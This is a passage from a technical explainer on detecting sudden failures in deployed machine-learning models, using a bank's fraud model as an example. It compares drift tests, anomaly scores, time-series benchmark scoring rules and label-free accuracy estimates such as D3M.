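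### A comparison at production scale

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) reran three of the 2018 methods and got similar results, with average differences of 3 to 5 percentage points. They did not rerun the winning test on output probabilities. They then moved to a much larger data set, a table of about 137.5 million rows that feeds recommendations at Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer.

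The table had no true outcomes, so the researchers created an artificial yes-or-no outcome from other columns. They changed the rule for generating it partway through the data, either suddenly or in one of three slower patterns, without changing the inputs. They then divided the data into 50 batches of about 2.75 million rows each and compared every batch with a fixed reference, including the artificial outcome as a column.

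A faster approximation of MMD did best. When the change altered between 5 and 10 percent of outcomes, it raised an alarm in 80.4 percent of the affected batches and 3.2 percent of the unaffected ones. When the change altered less than 0.6 percent of outcomes, the method detected almost nothing, even though the batches were large. The reported false-alarm rate may be slightly too low, because the researchers set the threshold using some of the same unaffected batches. A bank also couldn't expect to match the detection rate while waiting for labels, because it would not yet have the outcome column.

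KS tests on individual columns raised an alarm in every batch, affected or not. The table included columns that resemble identification numbers, and such values can differ between any two parts of a table. An order number, for example, is always higher this week than last week. Including such columns is an easy mistake to make and to prevent. Pullu and colleagues recommend examining the source table before running any test. A team can also run its tests on two periods when nothing went wrong and see which columns raise an alarm.

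### Correlated data

The calculations so far assume that records are independent, which is often false for data from machines. Suppose a sensor writes each reading to the log four times. A batch of 1,000 rows holds only 250 independent readings, but the test still multiplies PSI by 1,000, so its statistic is four times too large. With ten bins, a test designed to give false alarms 5 percent of the time would give them about 90 percent of the time. Real readings are rarely exact copies, but neighbouring ones are often nearly the same. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) reports that its detector could raise alarms constantly on such data unless the researchers corrected for the correlation.

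In 2023, *A Nearest Neighbor-Based Concept Drift Detection Strategy for Reliable Condition Monitoring* reported that two-sample tests fail in condition monitoring because the reference data and the latest batch can differ even when nothing is wrong. These tests, such as KS and MMD, check whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Jourdan, who worked on the method, gives the example of a cutting tool that wears slowly. The reference data cover the tool's whole life, from new to worn out, but the latest batch covers only its present state. The two distributions differ greatly even though every reading is normal for a tool of that age. Defects are also more common in the reference than in daily use, because real ones are rare and engineers tend to stage them while collecting training data.

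The proposed remedy is to choose a new reference for each batch. For every new record, the program finds the most similar records in the reference data, considering only those whose true class matches the model's prediction. It then compares the batch with this smaller set. For example, it compares readings from a half-worn tool with readings from other half-worn tools. If the new readings are unlike anything in the reference data, even the most similar records differ greatly from them, and the test raises an alarm. According to Jourdan, this greatly reduced false alarms on a public data set about tool wear.

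The method can miss sudden failures because it ignores changes in how common each kind of record is. If the counting service goes down and every card's payment count becomes zero, the program may not detect the failure, because many past payments also had a count of zero. For payments, a simpler option is to compare Monday morning with earlier Monday mornings, which removes much of the daily and weekly pattern but would still show the extra zeros.

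### A fixed or a rolling reference

A fixed reference stays the same until someone replaces it, while a rolling reference covers the most recent data, such as the previous seven days. A rolling reference therefore adapts as customers' habits change. This helps with seasonal changes, but it can hide a sudden fault because the faulty data soon become part of the reference.

Suppose the bank compares each day's amounts with those of the previous seven days, using the same ten bins throughout. On the first full day in cents, PSI is 3.65. On the second day, one of the seven reference days is in cents, and PSI falls to 2.50. It is 0.36 by the sixth day and 0.11 on the seventh, which is below the 0.25 threshold, so the alarm clears. On the eighth day PSI is about zero. The amounts are still wrong, and with a label delay of 30 days, the bank will wait more than three weeks to see the damage in the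 first true outcomes.

Fixing the fault then causes a false alarm. If the upstream team goes back to euros after two weeks, the correct amounts differ from a reference that is entirely in cents. PSI is 3.65 again because swapping p and q doesn't change the result.

With a fixed reference, the alarm would have continued until someone repaired the fault. Jourdan recommends a fixed reference for factories because the model usually stays the same, and therefore so does the kind of data it can handle. The disadvantage is that harmless changes accumulate. For example, a bank that used last spring's payments as its reference would get alarms every December, and its staff might learn to ignore them.

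Some systems replace the reference only after an alarm. The detector in *What Changed?* (2026), for example, resets its reference to data from after the change. Resetting is reasonable if the world has changed and the team has retrained its model, but after a fault it would clear the alarm even sooner than a seven-day rolling reference would. The bank could use a rolling reference to find the moment of a sudden change and a fixed one to see whether the change persists. It should also keep the alarm open and keep faulty data out of the reference until a person has found the cause.

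### Shifts without harm and harm without shifts

A test can correctly detect a shift in the inputs that is harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a model on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. Their methods detected the shift, but the model was just as accurate. They also found a shift between the training and test sets of the original MNIST collection, which many researchers had assumed were split at random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. The difference was harmless, but far too large to be due to chance.

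The harm is sometimes harder to judge. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. A new lender makes an enquiry about everyone for its advertising, so every customer has one more enquiry, although nobody has become more likely to default. The researchers present this as having no real effect on the model's accuracy. That seems too optimistic, since the model would now overestimate the risk of some customers and the bank might refuse them loans. Like the switch to cents, this changes what the input means as well as its distribution.

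Harm can also occur when the distribution of inputs, P(X), has not changed. A model's score depends only on its inputs, so if P(X) and the model stay the same, the distribution of scores does too. If thieves change their methods without changing the overall pattern of payments, no test on inputs or scores can detect the change, however large the batch.

Pullu and colleagues confirmed this on 20 artificial data streams from five families, in which P(X) stays constant while P(Y|X) changes. PSI and the other tests on single inputs detected no change in four of the families, and detected one in the fifth only because of a flaw in the program that generated the data. MMD detected the change in all five, but only because the researchers included the true class in each record.

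When a test detects a shift, a small number of true outcomes can show whether it matters. Rabanser and colleagues train a classifier to tell new data from old, then ask a person to label the new cases that the classifier rates most likely to be new. If the deployed model gets many of these wrong, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, this took only one label for every 100 to 1,000 cases. After an alarm about 10,000 payments, the bank might need to phone only a few dozen cardholders instead of waiting a month for complaints.

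## Scoring single inputs and metrics for anomalies

An anomaly score rates how unusual a single input or measurement is compared with the reference data. A team sets a threshold and raises an alarm for any score above it, so the team can react to the first faulty payment without waiting for a batch. Batch tests need dozens or thousands of records, and in experiments by Rabanser and colleagues they often missed changes that affected only one image in ten.

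### Distance from normal data

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the average, allowing for how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. For an input x, its square is

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the mean of the reference data and Σ is their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean.

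Suppose the bank scores each payment on its amount (a) and the customer's usual amount (b). It takes the logarithm of both features and rescales them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is 0.9, the formula becomes D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19. A large payment from a customer who usually spends a lot (a = 2, b = 2) scores 4.2. The same payment from a customer who usually spends little (a = 2, b = −2) scores 80. Each value is two standard deviations from its mean, so the bank couldn't tell the payments apart by checking each feature separately.

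The switch from euros to cents multiplies the amount by 100, which adds 4.6 to its logarithm. If the logarithms had a standard deviation of 1 before the switch, D² for a payment at the mean jumps from 0 to 112. For normally distributed data, a threshold of 18.4 gives one false alarm in 10,000 payments, so the first payment in cents would almost certainly raise an alarm. Real payments include more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the bank would probably need a higher threshold.

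The formula treats the reference data as a single cluster around one average. If customers make many small purchases and many large rent payments but few payments in between, a faulty amount between the two can look normal. The nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem by measuring how far an input is from the k-th most similar reference record. A payment between the two groups has no close neighbours, so it gets a high score. But the method needs clean reference data. If the reference still contains an hour of payments from last month's fault, the same fault will look normal when it returns.

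### Isolation forests and autoencoders

An isolation forest scores an input by how easily random splits separate it from other records. The program builds many decision trees, each from a small sample of the reference data. At each step it picks a feature and a cut-off at random and divides the records, until each one is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Unusual records tend to end up alone after few splits. The score is

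s = 2^(−h/c),

where h is the average number of splits for the input and c is the number expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 records. An ordinary payment scores about 0.5, and one that takes only four splits scores 0.76.

This method works well for extreme values and needs no assumption about the shape of the data. It is weaker when a fault affects one feature out of many, because most splits use the others. It can also miss odd combinations of ordinary values, since each split uses only one feature.

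An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. Its anomaly score is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the n original values and the rebuilt ones:

(1/n) Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)².

An autoencoder trained on normal payments learns that a payment's amount usually matches the customer's typical spending, so it reconstructs a mismatched payment badly. However, Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that a linear autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct inputs arbitrarily far from the normal data, as long as they lie in a direction the network has learned.

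This problem could affect the fraud model if the upstream system switched both the amount and the customer's usual amount to cents. Both values would rise together and still match, so an autoencoder that compresses the two features into one number would rebuild them almost perfectly. D², however, would rise to about 22 for an average payment.

Bouman and Heskes also found the problem in non-linear networks. They trained one on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then constructed an image that resembled none of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for a normal image was 8.47. They searched for such images deliberately, and the problem didn't appear in every training run, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an autoencoder would miss a real fault. They recommend running a similar search before relying on an autoencoder.

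### The model's own confidence

A classifier also produces numbers that can serve as an anomaly score at almost no extra cost. It calculates a raw score f for each class and converts these scores into probabilities. Its confidence is the largest probability, and low confidence suggests an unusual input. The energy score uses the raw scores directly:

E(x) = −ln Σ exp(fₖ).

Higher energy suggests a more unusual input. Raw scores of 10 and 0 give the same confidence as 2 and −8, about 99.995 percent, because confidence depends only on the difference between the scores. The energies are about −10 and −2, so the second input looks more unusual by this measure.

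Both scores can reveal a fault that causes low-confidence predictions, such as a blurred camera lens, but they can miss one that causes confident wrong predictions. For instance, after the switch to cents, the fraud model might assign a very high probability of fraud to an entry of 2,500.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, compared these scores on 44 models that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They tested how well each score detects things outside those classes, a task called out-of-distribution detection, using five collections of photographs meant to show such things. For each score, they set the threshold to accept 95 percent of normal photographs and counted how many unfamiliar ones also passed.

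| Score | Unfamiliar photographs accepted as normal |
|---|---|
| Energy | 53.0% |
| Confidence | 52.7% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance after rescaling | 34.9% |

These are averages over all the models. The best single result was 17.7 percent. Some of the collections contain a few familiar objects, which makes every method look slightly worse than it is. The Mahalanobis scores here measure the distance to the nearest class average, using the model's internal features, which are the numbers it calculates just before the raw class scores.

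The rescaling in the last row gives every internal feature vector the same length. Without it, plain black or single-colour images can pass as normal because they produce small feature values. On one model, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance failed 14 of 17 tests with simple artificial images, meaning it accepted at least 10 percent of the images as normal. With rescaling, it failed none. A black image is a useful test when monitoring cameras, since a dead camera may produce one.

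Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better formulas cannot solve the underlying problem, which is that a classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes, and these may not be the ones that reveal something new. They trained a model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance was higher for a random dog than for a random normal image only 53.7 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. Confidence has a different flaw, because a model can be unsure about a normal photograph that contains two objects.

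Rescaling improves the results, so the formula still matters, but the criticism is convincing for new classes that resemble old ones. Broken data feeds often change inputs more crudely, and some of these failures should be easier to catch.

Even the best of these scores produce many false alarms. A threshold that accepts 95 percent of normal inputs rejects the other 5 percent, or about 500 of the bank's 10,000 daily payments. If ten payments were unusual and the score caught 65 percent of them, staff would have to find six or seven real cases among about 500 false ones.

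### A frozen feature and a few corrupted payments

Some sudden faults make every individual input look normal. Suppose the service that supplies each customer's account age fails, and a program substitutes the average age. Account age is one of ten features and is unrelated to the other nine. In normal data, each feature adds 1 to D² on average, so the mean score is 10. Account age now always equals its mean and adds nothing, so the mean score falls to 9. Individual scores have a standard deviation of about 4.5, which hides a drop of 1. An alarm for high scores also becomes slightly less likely to go off.

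In a batch, however, the standard deviation of account age drops to zero, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is at least 0.5 because every new value is the same. With 20 payments, the threshold for a 5 percent false-alarm rate is about 0.29, so a batch test could find the fault in three minutes. Averaging the anomaly scores over 500 payments would also work, because the average has a standard error of only 0.2, which makes a fall from 10 to 9 obvious.

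The result would be different if the frozen feature were closely related to another one. If the customer's usual amount is stuck at its average, a large payment (a = 2, b = 0) from a customer who normally spends that much scores 21 instead of 4.2.

A record can also be suspicious because it is too average. Li and colleagues distinguish density from typicality. Values near the centre can be individually likely, although very few real records lie there. With ten independent, normally distributed features, only about 2 payments in 10,000 have a D² below 1. If the program filled all ten features with their averages, D² would be 0 for every payment, and an alarm for very low scores would catch the error.

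A fault that affects very few inputs can be visible in the scores of single inputs but not in a metric computed over all of them. Suppose one shop's card terminal starts sending the amounts of its ten daily payments in cents. The share of the bank's payments in the top bin of amounts grows from 10 percent to less than 10.1 percent. The population stability index (PSI) is about 0.00001, so n × PSI is about 0.1, far below the threshold of 16.9. But each of the ten payments has a D² of roughly 112, high enough to raise an alarm, so the bank could hold them for review before anyone relied on the model's answer. Daily alarms would rise from about 1 to 11.

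### Spikes and steps in operating metrics

That number of alarms is also worth monitoring. Teams commonly record it over time, along with metrics such as the model's mean score and its latency (the time it takes to respond). A spike is a brief jump in a metric, while a step is a jump to a new level that lasts. A spike in latency may come from one slow database request, but a step may mean that a server has failed and the others are doing its work.

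The first high reading looks the same whether it is a single spike or the start of a lasting change. Suppose latency is normally 100 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 5, and a reading of 150 arrives. That is 10 standard deviations too high, but a team needs later readings to tell whether the increase will last. If the team measures once a minute, waiting for three high readings in a row avoids alarms for single spikes but delays alarms for lasting changes by two minutes.

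Many detectors compare each reading with the mean and standard deviation of recent ones, so that they adapt to daily changes. Suppose a detector uses the previous 60 minutes and raises an alarm when a reading is more than 3 standard deviations above the mean. If latency jumps from 100 to 150 and stays there, the alarm lasts only six minutes. By the seventh minute, the window contains six high readings, which have raised its mean to 105 and its standard deviation to about 16, so a reading of 150 is only 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. Someone who checks ten minutes after the fault would see no alarm, although every response is still 50 percent slower than before.

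This happens much faster than in batch comparisons because the step also inflates the standard deviation. A single spike has a milder effect. For the next hour, a reading of 120 would be 2.4 standard deviations above the mean instead of 4, so the detector would miss it. As with batches, the remedy is a fixed reference or a window that leaves out suspicious readings. Control charts such as CUSUM instead add up deviations from a fixed target.

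Some detectors compare each reading only with the previous one. A step then produces one large difference, while a spike produces two, one up and one down. This distinguishes the two, but a step is detectable only in its first minute. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (Wu and Keogh, 2020) uses this kind of rule and also suggests flagging three identical readings in a row to detect a series that has suddenly become constant. Three identical latencies probably mean that the measuring program has frozen, but three alert counts of zero may just mean that nothing went wrong.

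### Benchmarks for metric series

In *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark close to the problem of sudden failure. They tested 18 detectors on 215 recordings of a data storage system, each tracking 171 metrics once a minute for 18 hours. In many of the recordings they deliberately caused failures. They instantly disconnected disks, cut servers off from the network and killed programs, and in some runs they gradually worsened a network connection. The failures lasted from one minute to more than nine hours, so the data contain both spikes and steps. Because the researchers caused each failure, they know exactly when it began.

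Older benchmarks have a poor reputation, largely because of Wu and Keogh. They describe four flaws: anomalies that are too easy to find, too many anomalies, wrong labels, and a tendency for anomalies to come at the end of a recording. They solved 316 of 367 series from Yahoo with a single line of code, which typically compared the change between neighbouring readings with a limit. Many researchers had used these series to show the value of complex neural networks.

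Wu and Keogh searched for the best settings for each series, so that line of code is not a ready-made detector. If a simple limit can separate the anomalies, success on the same data is weak evidence for a complicated method, though they accept that the method may still be useful. The Yahoo series also provide little evidence of how well a method detects steps, because the average anomaly lasts only 2.5 readings in the 30 series that *Tiny but Trusted* (2026) uses.

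By contrast, anomalies in a power-consumption series from the same selection in *Tiny but Trusted* last 750 readings on average.

*Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) responds to the complaint about anomalies at the end of recordings by pointing out that systems usually run normally and then fail, so this order may be a natural part of the problem. That is true of many machines, but a detector could exploit this order by always flagging the last few readings. Such a detector would be useless in a live system, where nobody knows when the recording ends.

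Newer work often uses TSB-AD, a 2024 collection by Liu and Paparrizos. According to *PaAno* (2026), TSB-AD corrects inconsistent labels and has a more realistic spread of anomalies. But *Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) objects that many of its single-metric series are columns from larger recordings, which can inflate results.

### Credit for a whole interval

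Researchers also disagree about how to score a detector when an anomaly lasts for many readings. Under a common rule called point adjustment, a detector that flags any one reading in an anomaly gets credit for all of them. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains the original reasoning that, after one alarm, a person can look at the data and find the rest of the anomaly.

Random guessing does very well under this rule. Suppose a recording has 10,000 readings, 500 of which form a single anomaly, and a detector flags 1 percent of readings at random. It will flag about five anomalous readings and raise about 95 false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged readings that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous readings that the detector flags. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

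| Scoring rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reading counts separately | 5% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Point adjustment | 84% | 100% | 0.91 |
| Point adjustment for recall only | 5% | 100% | 0.10 |

The last row follows a suggestion in *Navigating the Metric Maze* to calculate precision before the adjustment. This method still counts an anomaly as detected after one alarm, which is sensible because one alarm is enough to alert a person, but it also counts false alarms properly.

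Another remedy is to limit how late the first alarm can come. *Time-Series Anomaly Detection Service at Microsoft* (2019) argues that operators don't need an alarm at every point in an anomaly, provided the first one comes soon enough. It counts an anomaly as detected only if the alarm comes at most seven readings after the anomaly starts for data collected every minute, three for hourly data and one for daily data. The random detector in the example would meet the seven-minute limit only about 8 percent of the time. This rule suits sudden failures better than one that counts every reading, because an alarm in the first minute is far more useful than hundreds an hour later.

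Researchers have since proposed many replacements for point adjustment. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested 11 of them by comparing random detectors with the best of six real ones. On 250 series with one anomaly each, a single random attempt rarely reached 90 percent of the best real score. Even under the worst replacement, it did so on only 11 percent of series. When Lyu took the best of 41 random attempts, the share rose to 98 percent under that measure but was only 8 percent under VUS-PR, a measure based on precision and recall that Stanzione and colleagues also use. Anomalies made up about 0.3 percent of readings in a typical series, so random alarms almost always had low precision, no matter how many times Lyu repeated them.

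VUS-PR was less reliable on the Numenta benchmark, where the best random attempt scored close to the real detectors on 25 percent of series. A bank runs its detector only once on each day's data, so repeated attempts matter mainly when it reads published results. It should check how many runs the researchers made and whether they reported only the best.

A high score doesn't guarantee a fast alarm either. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on systems that learn by trial and error. It measures how well the detectors rank abnormal moments above normal ones and how long they take to raise an alarm. The detector that ranked moments best was often not the fastest. The Numenta benchmark's score is designed to reward early detection, as *A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes, but Wu and Keogh find the score very hard to interpret. A team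 would learn more from two separate figures, the detection delay and the number of false alarms per day.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

None of these scores directly measures whether the monitored model was wrong. In tests with unfamiliar photographs, the model has no correct class to choose, so every answer is an error. But a live model also makes mistakes on familiar inputs. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that researchers usually evaluate the detection of these mistakes separately from the detection of unfamiliar inputs, although a deployed classifier faces both at once. A perfect detector for the ten corrupted payments would not flag any of the fraud model's 500 ordinary errors a day.

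A model can also answer correctly on an unusual input. Li and colleagues argue that a model should often cope with mild changes, such as images from a different hospital, rather than flag them. They tested a training method that teaches a model to be unsure about unusual images. The method improved detection on most of their tests with new classes. But it reduced accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10 percent, so a team that chose it for its detection results could end up with a worse model.

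The labels in metric benchmarks mark unusual events, which may be harmless. In Numenta's series on New York taxi demand, the labelled anomalies are the marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. A good forecasting model might predict Christmas demand accurately. In the storage benchmark, Stanzione and colleagues label a killed program as a failure even though the system quickly shares its work among the other programs.

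The reverse case is more dangerous for the bank. If the bank accidentally went back to last month's fraud model, the model could miss the newest kinds of fraud while a detector with a perfect score on all of these benchmarks correctly found nothing unusual.

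## Estimating accuracy when the true outcomes arrive late

If the bank could measure its fraud model's error rate promptly, it could detect the accidental return to last month's version. The most direct check on a model measures the share of recent predictions that were wrong and raises an alarm when that share exceeds a set limit, such as the bank's 7 percent. This check works whatever the cause, because a software bug, a faulty chip and a new tactic among thieves all raise the error rate.

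According to *STUDD* (2021), the vast majority of methods for detecting concept drift track a model's performance and assume that the true outcome is available right after the prediction. In practice, any wait for the outcomes delays detection by the same amount, and some outcomes never arrive.

Real delays vary from case to case, and the outcomes that arrive early can reveal a failure sooner. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) treats the delay as random, so some outcomes arrive much sooner than average. Suppose the fraud model misses 100 frauds a day and cardholders report 10 percent of them within two days. The bank expects about 10 reports by then, with a standard deviation of about 3. If a fault doubles the number of missed frauds, about 20 reports arrive, so the bank could notice the problem after two days instead of a month.

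The bank has to compare each day's payments with earlier days' payments at the same age, because two-day-old payments always have fewer reported frauds than month-old ones. It also has to watch for changes in how people report fraud. If its app started notifying customers of every payment, they would report frauds sooner, and the model would seem to have suddenly become worse.

### A simulation of label delay

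Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, tested how label delay affects an alarm. They trained a model on a mental health survey of technology workers to predict whether a person had sought treatment. They then built a program that generates artificial respondents with similar statistical relationships. They used it to weaken one relationship by 50 percent over 20 steps, so that people who said their mental health interfered with their work became less likely to seek treatment. The model increasingly predicted treatment for people who had not sought it.

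The alarm tracked precision, the share of people predicted to have sought treatment who had done so. It went off when precision fell more than 5 percentage points below its starting value of 78.3 percent. Each step had 500 artificial people, which the researchers treated as 1.7 days of use.

| Label delay | Delay in steps | First alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Step 6, after about 10 days |
| One week | 4 | Step 10, after about 17 days |
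| One month | 18 | None within the 20 steps |
| One year | 219 | None within the 20 steps |

With a month's delay, the alarm would have come at step 24 if the simulation had continued, so it is missing partly because the simulation ended too early. Even the instant alarm was unsteady, and it stayed on continuously only from step 10. Precision was down 4.9 points at step 5, 10.0 at step 6 and 3.4 at step 7. Each measurement used roughly 270 positive predictions, which gives a standard error of about 2.5 points.

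The simulated change was gradual. After an abrupt failure, label delay would postpone the alarm by the same amount, but the model would perform at its worst throughout the wait.

### Estimates from the model's confidence

A team can try to estimate accuracy without waiting for outcomes. The simplest method averages the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 95 percent of its answers with 95 percent confidence are correct. If c(x) is the confidence for input x, the estimated accuracy on n new inputs is

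(1/n) Σ c(xᵢ).

A second method counts the predictions whose confidence is above a threshold. The team sets the threshold on labelled reference data so that the share of predictions above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model is right on 95 percent of the reference data, 95 percent of its predictions on that data lie above the threshold. The share of new predictions above the same threshold is the estimate of current accuracy.

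Suppose the fraud model scores ten payments with confidences of 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.91 and 0.80. The average is 0.95, so the first method estimates an accuracy of 95 percent. If the threshold is 0.82, nine of the ten confidences are above it, so the second method estimates 90 percent. A real team would use far more payments, since with only ten, a single payment crossing the threshold changes the second estimate by ten percentage points.

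Both methods can detect a fault that lowers the model's confidence. If a missing feature lowered the average confidence to 0.80, the first method would estimate an error rate of 20 percent. But, like confidence scores for single inputs, both methods can miss a fault that makes the model confidently wrong. Suppose all ten answers above were correct, and the last payment was a legitimate one of €25. After the switch to cents, it arrives as 2,500, and the model classifies it as fraud with a confidence of 0.99. If the other nine answers stay the same, the true accuracy falls from 100 to 90 percent. However, the average confidence rises to 0.97 and all ten confidence scores are now above the threshold, so both accuracy estimates rise.

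Averaging confidence gives the correct accuracy only if c(x) equals the model's true probability of being correct on the inputs it now receives. Good calibration on the reference data doesn't guarantee this for values absent from that data.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) introduces MOVAL, a tool that estimates performance from several kinds of confidence score. It reports that MOVAL reduced the error of estimated accuracy by 36.4 percent compared with existing methods, and by 51 to 52 percent for models that outline structures in medical images. These reductions are relative, so they don't show how far MOVAL's estimates are from the truth. The tool is mainly for acquisition shifts, in which images come from different scanners or settings. Performance is easier to estimate under these shifts because a new scanner changes the picture but not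 the patient's disease.

### Reweighting past errors

Another approach, called importance weighting, starts from errors the team has already measured and gives more weight to the kinds of input that have become more common. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), the method weights each labelled reference record by how common its features are in the new data relative to the reference data.

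Suppose 10 percent of the reference payments were late-night phone payments, with an error rate of 14 percent, and the rest had an error rate of 4 percent. The overall rate was 5 percent. If late-night payments now make up 40 percent of the total, the bank multiplies their weight by 4 and that of the others by 2/3. The estimated error rate becomes

0.40 × 14% + 0.60 × 4% = 8%,

which exceeds the tolerance of 7 percent. The bank would learn this on the first day, without a single new outcome.

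Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. A common measure of the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 1,000 labelled reference payments, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 2,000, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,000 = 500. The estimate is therefore about as precise as one from 500 equally weighted payments. If the new payments were unlike any in the reference, weighting could not help, because the bank would have no past errors on similar payments to count.

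Importance weighting also assumes that each kind of payment is as hard to classify as before. In drift terms, P(X) can change but P(Y|X) must stay the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* notes that researchers have mostly studied performance estimates under strong assumptions like this one, but a real change in customers can happen at the same time as a fault in the data.

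### Comparing the model with plausible alternatives

Disagreement methods compare the predictions of several models that fit the reference data equally well, to find inputs for which those data don't determine the correct answer. The models mostly agree on inputs similar to the reference data but may differ on others. When two models give different answers, at least one is wrong, so more disagreement than usual suggests that the deployed model has become less accurate.

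An earlier method, Detectron, trains new alternative models for each incoming batch, so it needs the training data and a lot of computing power during deployment. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) propose D3M, a less demanding method with three steps.

In the training step, the team builds a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible raw scores for each class instead of a single score. The model predicts the class with the highest average probability over that range.

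The calibration step doesn't require true outcomes. A program draws a random batch of m inputs from reference data that the model did not train on. For each input, it draws random scores from the range, converts them into probabilities and picks a class at random according to those probabilities. The m chosen classes form one alternative set of answers, and the set's disagreement rate is the share that differs from the model's answers. The program creates 5,000 such sets for the batch and records the highest disagreement rate. It does this for 1,000 batches, which gives 1,000 reference rates.

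In the deployment step, the program collects m new inputs and calculates their maximum disagreement rate, φ, in the same way. It raises an alarm if

φ ≥ the 1 − α quantile of the reference rates,

where α is the intended false-alarm rate. With α = 0.10, the threshold is the value that 90 percent of the reference rates do not exceed.

Because the program draws the classes independently for each input, the disagreement rate depends on the model's average confidence. At the method's standard setting, a payment with a confidence of 0.95 gets a different class in 5 percent of the draws. The table shows the result for batches of 20 payments that all have the same confidence. With a reference confidence of 0.95 and α = 0.10, the threshold is 7 disagreements.

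| Confidence in every payment | Usual maximum over 5,000 sets | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, as in the reference | 6 of 20 | Usually not |
| 0.80 | 11 or 12 of 20 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 3 of 20 | No |

D3M would therefore miss a fault that makes the model confidently wrong, just as average confidence does. The example also produces false alarms in about 16 percent of normal batches instead of 10 percent, because the count is always a whole number and the rule includes ties. Larger batches reduce this problem.

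### What D3M detected

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public data sets in which a model is known to lose accuracy. The heart-disease model was trained on data from patients in Cleveland and Hungary, then applied to patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. CIFAR-10.1 contains 2,000 photographs that resemble those in CIFAR-10 but are slightly harder for most models. The Camelyon17 model was trained to detect cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, using tissue images from three hospitals, and was then applied to images from another. The table gives the share of batches from the new source that D3M flagged.

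| Data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs | 100 inputs | 200 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Camelyon17 | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

With 200 inputs, D3M detected nearly every shift. The bank receives 200 payments in about half an hour, so if D3M worked as well there, it would detect a shift far sooner than waiting for disputes would. With 50 inputs, Detectron did better than D3M on the heart-disease data (82 percent) and CIFAR-10.1 (83 percent), and slightly worse on Camelyon17 (96 percent).

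The researchers discarded runs with false-alarm rates of 10 percent or more and continued until they had ten runs below that limit. A real team could do the same, since it can test for false alarms on reference data before deployment. But the researchers also tuned D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the shifts in question. A bank can't tune its monitor on a fault that hasn't happened yet, so it should expect lower detection rates. Detection rates also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points on batches of 50 heart patients.

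The fourth test used hospital records of more than 200,000 patients to predict death within 14 days. When the researchers applied the model to later half-years up to the end of 2021, its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually replaced the test patients with people over 85. Performance fell sharply, and D3M and the other methods all detected the larger shifts. The researchers show the alarm rates only in charts, and the false-alarm level is 5 percent in the captions but 10 percent in the text. The test on later half-years is more informative because it includes a real change over time that did little harm, and a useful monitor must avoid raising alarms about such changes.

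The paper also gives mathematical guarantees about disagreement, but not about accuracy. To connect the two, Nguyen and colleagues assume that the correct answer for each input stays the same. They also require the disagreement rate to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the model's original error rate and κ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any event can differ between the old and new inputs. But disagreement between two models is such an event, so its rate can rise by at most κ. This required rise is therefore impossible for a model that makes any errors, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than this proof.

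Their analysis also describes a case where larger batches don't help. If the original model is poor, plausible alternatives may disagree with it as much on the reference data as on the new data. The chance of an alarm is then at most about the false-alarm rate, even though the model has become worse.

### Why some failures are invisible without outcomes

All these methods are label-free, meaning they use no true outcomes from after the change. Like tests on inputs or scores, they provably cannot detect a change in P(Y|X) if P(X) and the model stay the same.

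1. A label-free monitor calculates some number T from the new inputs and the model's outputs. It may also use stored reference data and random draws, as D3M does.
2. The model is the same as before, so its outputs depend only on the inputs. T is therefore a function of the inputs, the stored data and the random draws.
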